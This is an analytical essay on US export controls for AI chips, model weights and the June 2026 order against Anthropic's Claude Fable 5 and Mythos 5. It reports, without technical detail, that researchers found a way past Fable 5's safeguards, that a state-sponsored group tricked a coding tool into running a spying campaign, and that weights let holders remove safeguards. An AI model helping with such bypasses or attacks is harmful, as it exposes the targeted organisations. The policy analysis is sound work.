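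Lewis's satellite and encryption cases are weaker than he suggests. The American share of satellite manufacturing recovered while the strict rules were still in force, and nobody knows how much business the software companies lost. Lewis also chose his own examples, and nearly all of them are failures. One of the few successes he concedes is the control of designs for parts of military jet engines, where know-how matters as much as the finished product. Know-how may matter in the same way for advanced chips, making them more like jet engines than encryption, because so few companies can make advanced chips or jet engines.

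The most important reply to Lewis is that chips, unlike code, cannot be copied. One copy of PGP could supply everyone who wanted it, but a smuggled chip can serve only a limited number of users, so a control that stops half the chips halves the buyers' supply. ChinaTalk adds that even a laboratory with a stolen model needs many chips to serve large numbers of customers.

But this answers only part of Lewis's argument. In the 1990s the government limited computer exports with a speed measure called MTOPS. Buyers got round it by combining slower chips, and officials had to keep raising the limit as chips improved. The 2026 rule addresses the first problem by adding up chips across linked data centres, but its threshold is still fixed, so BIS will have to raise it or review smaller and smaller clusters. Chips are hard to copy, but that doesn't stop China from learning to make better ones, and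 the controls give it a strong reason to try.

In *H200*, a version of the essay that he republished during the debate over that chip, Lewis recommends capturing the foreign market instead. The H200 sales are poor evidence for this advice, because Beijing kept most of the chips out after Washington opened the market. Lewis could reply that Beijing had learned from years of controls not to rely on American suppliers.

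### How the three precedents score

Nvidia sells chips across most of the world, so export rules have not followed the precedent of the nuclear monopoly, which shut out even allies. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that data centres in allied countries may still buy American chips, though they need to check who their customers are. Ownership also differs from the nuclear precedent, because the chips and their designer stayed in private hands, and a 15 percent share of some revenue does not make the government an owner.

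The encryption precedent did not correctly predict the government's decisions. Huang had argued, as software companies did in the 1990s, that keeping American products out would help foreign competitors, and in January 2026 the government loosened one control. But the precedent predicts that controls will fall once comparable products are available abroad. Chinese laboratories were still renting and smuggling American chips, which suggests that no Chinese supplier offered anything as good in sufficient numbers. Ten months later, the government tightened another control. The precedent's failure is understandable, because officials have less reason to give up controls on a scarce physical product.

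The prediction drawn from commercial space was correct but easy to meet, since it was only that chips would go to licensed buyers under rules that might tighten or loosen. The ban on selling Blackwell chips to China is consistent with this precedent, because American satellites were under a similar ban.

The role of scandal is a more specific resemblance. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that Huang resigned the week before the November rule, after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. The Treasury Secretary had also accused the Commerce Department of acting too slowly against Megaspeed. But Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns* reported in mid-2025 that officials had already drafted restrictions on chip shipments to the two countries, so the scandal probably explains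 the rule's timing better than its content. Nvidia reinstated Huang within weeks, after Trump lobbied for his return.

The satellite rules changed with administrations and Congresses, whereas a single administration made most of the reversals on chips. In under two years, it restricted the H20, allowed its sale, allowed sales of the H200 and then restricted rentals. None of the precedents has an equivalent of the payment terms or of the use of chip controls in trade talks. On 9 November 2026, BIS extended its suspension of a related rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026) notes that the new date, 10 January 2027, matches the end of the trade truce with China.

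Nearly all the chip controls so far are agency rules, which are easier to reverse than the 1998 satellite statute was. Senators have proposed letting Congress review licences to sell advanced AI chips to China, which would make it harder for a president to bargain with those licences.

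## Model weights: a control that was never enforced

Chip controls limit who can train a frontier model, but a company that stole or bought the weights of a finished American model could skip the months of training and the thousands of chips it required. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS added model weights to the Commerce Control List in what is usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule, but it was never enforced.

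### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send chips or model weights anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended mainly on the country. It sorted countries into three groups.

| Destination | Advanced chips | Controlled model weights |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No licence, if the buyer accepts certain conditions | No licence, if the recipient meets security conditions |
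| Most other countries, including India, Brazil and Poland | Small orders without a licence, larger ones within a national quota | Presumption of denial |
| Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, including China | The existing strict rules | Presumption of denial |

The restrictions on a company depended on both where its headquarters were and where it operated. The Paris office of an Indian company did not qualify for the French exception, while an American company could keep controlled weights in its own data centre in Brazil if the site was secure enough.

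According to Mondaq, a buyer in the middle group could receive chips with a total processing performance of up to 26.9 million without a licence, or about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100s. For larger orders, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would presume approval until the country had used up its quota, and then refuse. A company that agreed to strict security measures could become a "validated end user". Its chips would then not count against the country's quota, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

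### What ECCN 4E091 covered

Each entry on the Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose to control weights because the other parts of a model are easier to get. Developers often publish a model's design, and rivals can work out much of the rest, but without the weights the model produces nonsense. Anyone with the weights can also remove the safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping with a weapon. BIS planned to refuse most applications from outside the partner countries because a single leak could put the model permanently in the hands of a terrorist group.

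The threshold depends on how developers count operations. In the simple network that BIS used as an example, each piece of training data takes two operations per weight to produce an output and four more to work out how the weights should change:

*operations = 6 × number of weights × pieces of training data*

By this formula, a model with 1 trillion weights would reach 10²⁶ operations after training on about 17 trillion pieces of text, each about the length of a short word.

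A company might try to stay under the threshold by training a small model on a large model's output. When a closed model's unpublished output accounted for more than a tenth of another model's training, the rule added the closed model's training operations to the other model's total. For example, if a company trained a closed model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and used its unpublished output as most of the training data for a second model, the rule controlled both, even if the second model needed only 10²⁴ operations of its own.

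The rule also covered foreign models trained on chips subject to American export controls. A Swiss company that trained a large enough closed model on Nvidia chips in Geneva would have needed permission from the US government to send the weights to India.

BIS classified weights as technology, so sharing them with a foreign employee in the United States could be a deemed export. But the rule exempted employees of companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country. An Indian engineer at an American laboratory could therefore work on the weights without a licence.

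The control on model weights did not apply to customers who used a model over the internet. A bank in Delhi could keep paying for access to an American model even if BIS would have refused to let it hold a copy. According to Mondaq, BIS did not think any existing model met the criteria for control when it issued the rule, but it expected some to meet them soon.

### The exclusions

The control did not apply to published weights, however large the model, and their developers did not have to notify BIS or ask for a review. A downloadable model did not necessarily count as published, because export law has its own definition of the term. Mondaq notes that whether a model qualified could depend on its licence terms.

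Under this exclusion, an American company could have posted the weights of its best closed model online for everybody, including the Chinese army, even though BIS would normally have refused to let it send the same weights to one customer in India. Companies that make their money selling access to a closed model had little reason to do this.

The rule also exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open-weight model. The measure was the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best open one, using the most efficient published methods. If that number was above 10²⁶, it became the new threshold.

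Another exclusion let companies modify an open model and keep the new version closed. The additional training could use up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or a quarter of the number needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. The first figure is 2 × 10²⁵ in the introduction to the rule but 2.5 × 10²⁵ in the control list entry.

In the example below, company A trains a closed model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations and company B trains one with 5 × 10²⁶. Someone then publishes a much stronger open-weight model.

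| | Before the new open model | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Operations needed to match the best open model | 6 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Threshold for control | 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Company A's model | Controlled | Free |
| Company B's model | Controlled | Controlled |
| Extra training allowed on an open model | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |

Company A can now send its weights abroad without a licence, although its model has not changed. The reasoning is that a hostile government would not bother to steal A's model if it could download a better one.

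The measure works less well if the new open model is strong because its developer found a way to train with less computation. Suppose the open model is better than A's, but anyone can match it with 5 × 10²⁵ operations by following the published method. Read literally, the rule would leave the threshold at 10²⁶, and A's model would stay controlled even though a better one was available to everyone. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the exclusion covered any closed model less powerful than the best open one, which suggests that it wanted a different result. It would probably have had to issue guidance.

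The exclusion applied to open models from any country, so a Chinese laboratory could have released an American company's weights from control by publishing a better open model. The exclusion resembles the 2020 rule for imaging satellites, which also loosens when a foreign rival catches up, and is almost the opposite of Clinton's 1996 order on encryption. BIS also cited foreign availability as a reason for setting the threshold as high as 10²⁶, since weaker models were already stored all over the world.

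### Withdrawal in two steps

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. Its two objections, both mostly about chips, were that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with the countries in the middle group.

The announcement did not repeal the regulation, and ECCN 4E091 remained in place for another eighteen months. During that time, companies had only the government's assurance that it would not apply the control. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) dates the formal end to 19 November 2026, when the rule on rented chips took effect. That rule removed the entry for weights and, as Holland & Knight note, the provision covering models trained abroad. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote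 Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the new rule describes the Diffusion Rule as one that "has never been enforced".

Export law can still apply to weights even though the entry was removed. The EAR still cover most unpublished American technology, and BIS kept its power to send a company an is-informed letter.

### Federal policy on open weights

The exemption for published weights followed a position the Commerce Department had already taken. In July 2024 its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found too little evidence to justify restricting open-weight models at that time. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. It focused on marginal risk, the harm people could do with open weights beyond what they could already do with closed models or ordinary software.

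The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reached the same conclusion six months later. It thought the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, and that the benefits of publishing model weights outweighed the risks "for now". Small research groups could use open weights to study safety and defences against cyberattacks, and small companies had used them to build many of the best translation programs. BIS also said the government would keep watching the risks, so a more dangerous open model could have ended the exemption.

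The Trump administration went further and encouraged open weights. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that open models could become worldwide standards in business and research, so the United States needed leading open models of its own. The plan let each developer decide whether to publish, and proposed helping start-ups and academics get computing power. The two administrations had different attitudes, but developers had much the same legal right to publish weights under both.

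The new enthusiasm was partly a response to competition from China. On 20 January 2025, a week after BIS issued the Diffusion Rule, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which came close to a leading OpenAI model on several mathematics and programming tests. Other Chinese companies released strong open models, and by 2026 Americans were debating whether to restrict their use in the United States.

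People who favour restrictions worry that Chinese models may repeat official propaganda or contain hidden weaknesses, and that American companies could come to depend on them. American laboratories have also accused Chinese ones of training models on the output of American models. A Commerce Department testing centre gave the security worry some support in September 2025, when it reported that DeepSeek's models were much easier than American ones to trick into following malicious instructions. That is a reason to keep DeepSeek's models away from sensitive systems, but it does not show that anyone planted a weakness in them.

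Opponents of a general ban reply that a company can run downloaded weights on its own computers without sending data to China. A ban would also be hard to enforce against copies that people already have, and would take useful tools away from researchers and small firms. They would prefer better American open models. A ban on Chinese models in government offices would be much easier to defend, because the government can choose its own software without telling anyone else what to use.

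Export controls help little in this dispute because the models are coming into the country. The Commerce Department has separate powers over foreign technology that threatens national security, and used them in 2024 to ban sales of Kaspersky's Russian antivirus software. That ban could cut Kaspersky off from its customers and stop its updates, but a file of model weights keeps working without its maker.

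### Published weights and published encryption code

Even after the reform of 2000, programmers who posted encryption source code had to tell the government where it was, but the Diffusion Rule had no such requirement for people who published model weights.

The rule itself shows the difference, because in it BIS also reprinted the control-list entry for encryption software. A note in that entry still says that the government controls such software for its "functional capacity" and not for any information it contains, the distinction Clinton drew in 1996. BIS could have applied the same reasoning to weights, but it gave them the ordinary exemption for published material. The reasoning fits weights better than it fits encryption, because people can read encryption source code and learn a method from it, while a list of a trillion numbers is useful mostly because a computer can run it.

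One practical reason for the exemption is that strong open models were already widely used, and research and business depended on them. The exemption also spared the government a free-speech lawsuit like Bernstein's, whether or not BIS intended it.

### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment argument starts from the encryption cases. Junger protects source code in one federal circuit, but neither that ruling nor the withdrawn opinion in Bernstein extended the protection to object code.

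One view is that algorithms are protected speech but weights are not. An algorithm is a method that one researcher can explain to another in English, mathematics or source code. Weights are numbers that a computer sets during training. People don't write them individually and can't read them to learn what the developer thinks. On this view, weights are more like object code or a machine part, and the government could require a licence for them but not for research papers or training code. ECCN 4E091 likewise covered weights but not research papers or training code.

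Researchers can study weights to learn how a model represents facts or makes decisions, but that does not necessarily make sharing weights speech. Scientists also learn from blood samples and engines, and handing over an engine is not usually speech. The comparison with a music file is a stronger objection to the view that weights are unprotected. A song on a computer is also a long list of numbers that no one can read, yet the First Amendment protects it, so being unreadable can't be enough to put weights outside that protection.

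The better distinction is that a song file reproduces a performance somebody chose to record, while a model produces answers its developer has never seen. Even this is not clear-cut, since developers work hard to train models to answer in particular ways and may see the result as expressing their own values.

First Amendment protection for model weights would not settle whether the government could restrict them, because the court in Junger held that national security can outweigh that protection. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It accepted that the program was speech but found that the order targeted what the program did.

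The government would probably have a strong case for controlling a private transfer of closed weights to a foreign company, because the transfer is a commercial delivery rather than communication with the public. Stopping a developer from publishing weights would be harder to defend, especially after the NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions. A ban on downloading Chinese weights would raise a further question, because the Supreme Court held in 1965 that Americans have a right to receive political publications from abroad. The Diffusion Rule did not help settle these questions, because BIS never enforced the control on weights and no company had a refusal to challenge in court.

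### The three precedents and the withdrawn rule

The nuclear monopoly is a poor precedent for the control on model weights. The government left weights in private hands, allowed companies to share them with 18 partner countries and let anyone publish them. It did refuse exports to most of the world by default, which resembled US nuclear policy in 1946, but the refusal applied only to copies of the largest closed models, and customers in those countries could still use the models online.

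The encryption precedent correctly predicted that developers would be free to publish model weights. But it also predicted that the government would first try to prevent publication and then give way, and there was no such fight over weights. The commercial space precedent made no clear prediction about publication.

Judged strictly, the encryption and space precedents also failed to match what happened to export rules. Under the encryption precedent, controls would fall once comparable products appeared abroad. The exclusion for weaker closed models would have worked roughly like that, but the Commerce Department dropped the control for every model at once, including those with no open equivalent. Under the space precedent, licensing would continue, but the only licensing scheme written specifically for weights ended.

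These misses deserve little weight, and so does any claim that the withdrawal was a victory for liberalization. The State Department enforced its encryption rules for years before the government loosened them, so companies could point to lost sales and officials had to give up a control they were using. Nobody lost a sale because of ECCN 4E091. A new administration cancelled its predecessor's last-minute rule before the compliance date, and weights returned to roughly their legal position at the start of January 2025.

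The formal removal is not good evidence of a decision about weights either, because it came in a rule about chips. WilmerHale reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of that rule, and sees this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it. The dispute was about remote access to computing power, which the rule restricted.

Although nobody enforced the rule, its exemption for published weights is better evidence because it came from officials who wanted to control weights. They believed they could require a licence for closed weights anywhere in the world without a new law, but still chose to let developers publish. A later administration could reuse the text of ECCN 4E091, with or without that exemption.

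## The export order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

BIS never enforced its control on model weights. In June 2026, it instead used an is-informed letter to keep an American AI model away from foreigners. It had used the same kind of letter the year before to stop Nvidia from selling the H20 chip to China. The 2026 order lasted 18 days and was the first to use export controls to cut off access to an AI model.

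On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against misuse for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organizations in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Because Fable 5 used the same model, preventing the public from misusing this ability depended largely on its safeguards.

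### Eighteen days in June

The US government helped test Fable 5 before its release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had also approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The government then learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had reported a way past the safeguards.

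At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The order, quoted in NewsTimes' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the two models, to any destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere. (A re-export goes from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of hands inside one.) It also covered deemed exports, meaning releases to foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

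The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as users abroad, so blocking users by location would not have been enough. For example, it applied to an Indian engineer working in Chicago on a visa, but not to a colleague with a green card, because export rules exempt permanent residents. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer. Its older models stayed available.

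Anthropic and the government began negotiating almost at once. Anthropic's technical staff met officials nearly every day, and Lutnick spoke regularly with the company. On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some of them from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Four days later two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, and what would persuade him to lift the order, and requested answers by 26 June.

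On that day Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. Fortune (2026) reports that he said the company's work with the government had led to "significant progress". *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that he exempted a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The partners were American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

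Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore became available again first. This makes sense because the government could name and vet each organization that used it, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

Lutnick withdrew the whole order on 30 June. He cited a new BIS evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

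DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet its commitments.

Anthropic described its commitments in more detail:

- Officials would get earlier access to its most powerful new models and their safeguards, and Anthropic staff would help them run tests before release.
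- The company would tell the government about serious ways round its safeguards, and let officials test the repairs.
- It would set aside staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It would help to write a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says stops the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It is hard to tell how much the order achieved, because Anthropic had already been working with the government on testing for nearly two years and says some of the commitments continue that work.

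### Two legal grounds

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter of 12 June. The first was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

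The House members pointed out that the same Act requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the department identifies a technology as one of these. They asked whether Lutnick had followed that process. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications but do not have to approve an is-informed letter. That may be true of is-informed letters in general, but it does not obviously answer the question about the 2018 Act, because the Act has its own process.

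The second ground was a regulation that allows BIS to tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports about the models' abilities gave BIS a factual basis for finding such a risk. But the firm knows of no earlier case in which BIS used the regulation to require licences for every foreign person worldwide.

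Officials could argue that a worldwide rule was necessary because accounts are easy to share. A user in Toronto can submit requests for somebody in Beijing, and Anthropic will see only a Canadian customer. That is a good reason to make the company check its customers more carefully, but a much weaker one for locking out its own foreign engineers.

Earlier is-informed letters were narrower. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS has fairly regularly used them to stop exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers, often before publishing a broader rule. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could similarly create a temporary entry for AI on the Commerce Control List that sets technical limits. Every developer could then see which models were likely to worry the government.

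### Whether using a model is an export

A customer who asks Fable 5 a question gets an answer but does not receive the model. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated this kind of remote use of software as outside export control, as long as the provider did not hand over technology or source code. Companies relied on these opinions, and BIS still had them on its website when Lutnick sent his letter. The House had passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the bureau's powers to remote access, but it had not become law.

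In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three things the government might have been trying to control. Controls on each would affect very different groups of people.

| What the government controls | Whom this affects | How well it fits export law |
|---|---|---|
| The model weights | Foreign employees who work with the weights, but not ordinary users | Best, because the weights are an identifiable item |
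| Dangerous answers from the model | Foreign users who receive such answers | Arguable, because an answer can contain controlled information |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Doubtful, because the model never leaves the company's computers |

The second reading depends on the legal definition of "technology", which is information needed to develop, produce or use another item. If software for cyberattacks is a controlled item, then instructions for making it may be controlled technology. But most people who use Fable 5 never ask for such instructions. Rozenshtein writes that to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block the dangerous answers.

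Mayer Brown adds that the letter did not identify the items for which the models were supposedly necessary. The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, long before large language models existed.

Even the Biden administration's abandoned rule on model weights had left online customers alone. Lutnick's letter cut them off.

Rozenshtein calls the government's legal authority plausible. That seems fair for controlling the model weights, but the argument for controlling all foreign use is weak unless Congress changes the law.

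### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an American company whose software drafts and manages legal cases, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion had been building Fable 5 into its products and employed developers in Canada.

MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* quotes Legion's claim that Anthropic "took no independent action to restrict Legion's access". Legion made this claim to show that the government had caused the harm, even though Anthropic had switched the model off.

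The government withdrew the order a week after Legion filed its complaint, and Legion then dropped the case (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). No judge ruled on either of the letter's legal grounds or decided whether remote use is an export. In *Bernstein*, too, the government changed its rules before the appeals court could rehear the case, but that dispute had already lasted almost five years. A company that receives a similar letter will have no ruling to rely on, and the order may end before a court can rule.

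### Was the order justified?

*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Loveless, sets out the government's case. Export controls have always covered intangible technology as well as goods, and a frontier model has both civilian and military uses. If officials believed that foreigners could get past the safeguards and use the model for attacks, this was the kind of risk the controls exist to prevent. An is-informed letter also takes effect at once, while a public rule can take months.

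The worry about foreign intelligence services had a basis in fact. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked its coding tool into running a spying campaign against about thirty organizations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The campaign is good evidence that a foreign state will use an American commercial model if it can, but it doesn't show whether Fable 5's safeguards were good enough to stop one.

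David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix a serious weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. In his account, the order was a reluctant last resort. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no specific reason and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. It also claimed that competitors' models, which stayed on sale, could do everything that worried the government. After further tests, Anthropic repeated this claim about several weaker models.

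Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government never published evidence contradicting its account. When the House committee asked Kessler whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, which tests AI models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, their assessment offered no obvious support for a worldwide ban.

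Some critics suspected that the order was politically motivated. Earlier in the year, the Trump administration had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. But the government's caution extended beyond Anthropic. On 26 June OpenAI also limited the release of its new models at the government's request. The quick settlement is also hard to explain if the order was mainly meant to punish Anthropic.

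The order may also have made computer systems less safe while it lasted, because network defenders used these models to find weaknesses before attackers did. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, argues more broadly that all software has flaws, so a government that shuts down a model over one flaw could shut down almost any model.

Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear standards and a fair procedure. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the department was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

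On the public evidence, officials had a reasonable worry but chose a far broader remedy than it required. The best evidence is the exemptions of 26 June. If Lutnick could exempt Anthropic's foreign employees after two weeks, he could probably have done so in the first letter, when the company needed them to work on the repair. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading laboratories as high as 70 percent. Many of them will be citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not affect, but losing even a much smaller share would have seriously hurt a team in an emergency.

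### Allies and the GPS comparison

The order made no exception for allies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the models weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. CEPA describes angry Europeans and notes that nobody had received any warning or time to adjust. The first exemptions went to American organizations, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners.

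In *The Anthropic episode*, Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, argues that Europeans should not see the order as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at them. He thinks the security concern may have been legitimate or the response misguided, but that neither makes the order an attack on allies. He is probably right about the motive, since American customers lost the models too.

Woodward and Rogoyski describe access to American models as a privilege that the US government can withdraw within days, even from allies. Their argument does not depend on the motive for the order, because a British hospital that relied on Mythos 5 to protect its network would have been just as exposed if the order had been a mistake.

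The history of GPS supports their concern. The US military runs this satellite navigation system, and until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. It can also deny the signal in a particular region. Europeans built their own system, Galileo, partly because they did not want to depend on a foreign military, and China built BeiDou for similar reasons. Europeans still wanted an alternative after the United States stopped degrading the civilian signal, and the European Union approved Galileo's development almost two years later, in 2002.

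AI models differ from satellite navigation in two ways. Galileo offered its first services only in 2016, but a company that no longer trusts American AI can download an open-weight model the same day. But keeping up with the best models is much harder. A navigation satellite stays useful for many years, while the cost of a leading AI model grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. The United States and China also control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore think most countries can't expect to train frontier models of their own. They recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access, keep open-weight models in reserve, run models on computers they control, and share resources with their neighbours.

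Foreign developers quickly used the order in their marketing. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model the next day and advertised it as free of borders. A Japanese laboratory promised frontier ability without the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that the order pushed customers towards foreign models, but large models take a long time to build, so these releases must have been under way before Lutnick sent his letter. Chinese open models had also been gaining users for more than a year. The order may have sped up that growth, and CEPA calls the new doubts about American suppliers justified, but there are no figures yet on how many customers left because of the order.

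### PGP, uranium and satellite pictures

TechCrunch likened the order to the investigation of Phil Zimmermann over PGP. In both cases the government treated software from a private American developer as a danger in foreign hands. But PGP was already in circulation, while Anthropic kept its models on computers it controlled, so one letter was enough to cut off every user within hours.

Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* notes that the disputes of the 1990s had already established that export law can reach code. The new step was to take rules about separate transfers from one party to another and apply them to a service that people can use from anywhere at any time. The closest parallel from the encryption years may be the 1996 rule on posting code online, which was also formally about foreigners but affected Americans too. Unlike the order, that rule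 gave programmers a way to comply without taking the code down.

The prediction from the encryption precedent was that export controls would fall once comparable products appeared abroad, and it was wrong in this case. Comparable products existed by June, if Anthropic was right that a Chinese model could produce the results in Amazon's report, but Lutnick gave reduced risk as his reason for lifting the order. A later test also suggests that foreign models were still behind on harder tasks. In July, British and American government testers published an assessment of Kimi K3, a new Chinese open-weight model. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the leading American models, with their safeguards switched off, completed 28.5.

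For its first two weeks, the order resembled the nuclear monopoly. It denied the technology to everyone abroad, including allies, and to foreign scientists inside the United States. Graylin and Rosenwasser object that a commercial model "is not enriched uranium", because hundreds of millions of people already depend on it. The government soon acted as if it agreed. Congress took five years after 1946 to allow even limited sharing of nuclear data with other countries, but by the first Monday Lutnick's officials were discussing how to restore access to the models. Anthropic also owned the models throughout. The nuclear precedent therefore does not match the order on export rules or ownership.

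Commercial space is no better as a precedent for the export rules. It implied that licensing would continue, but the order was close to a flat ban at first, and then the licence requirement ended altogether.

The case resembles commercial space more closely in how permission was given. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", which sounds like the FAA approving a rocket. The difference is that the FAA publishes its safety limits in advance and has a deadline for deciding, while Anthropic had to find out during the negotiations what would satisfy the government. The order also never formally required permission to serve Americans, so it does not settle the question of approval before a domestic release.

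Shutter control is a better match. It lets the government make a satellite company temporarily stop selling pictures of an area. Like the export order, it interrupts a private service because of what foreigners might do with it, without taking over the company. However, satellite companies accept this condition when they get their licence, and the rule exempts pictures that foreign companies already sell. Anthropic had no licence and no such exemption. The comparison also benefits from hindsight, because shutter control was not among the predictions in the original table.

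Since withdrawing the order, the government has treated it as a warning to other developers. At the July hearing a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next company cooperate with the voluntary process in the president's June executive order. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

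## Government review of AI models before release

The June order against Anthropic restricted foreigners' use of two models that were already available. Rocket companies, by contrast, need a licence before they launch. At the start of December 2026, no federal law required similar permission to release an AI model. But the largest developers were regularly showing officials their strongest models before release, and OpenAI had limited a release at officials' request.

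### From compulsory reports to voluntary tests

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of powerful models to give the government their safety-test results and information about large computing clusters, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026). The requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold BIS later used in its control on model weights.

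The executive order required developers to report test results but gave nobody the power to stop a release, so a company could report alarming results one day and release the model the next. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports, but it never finished the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. He could do this without Congress because the reporting duty came from an executive order, whereas the licence requirement for space launches comes from an act of Congress.

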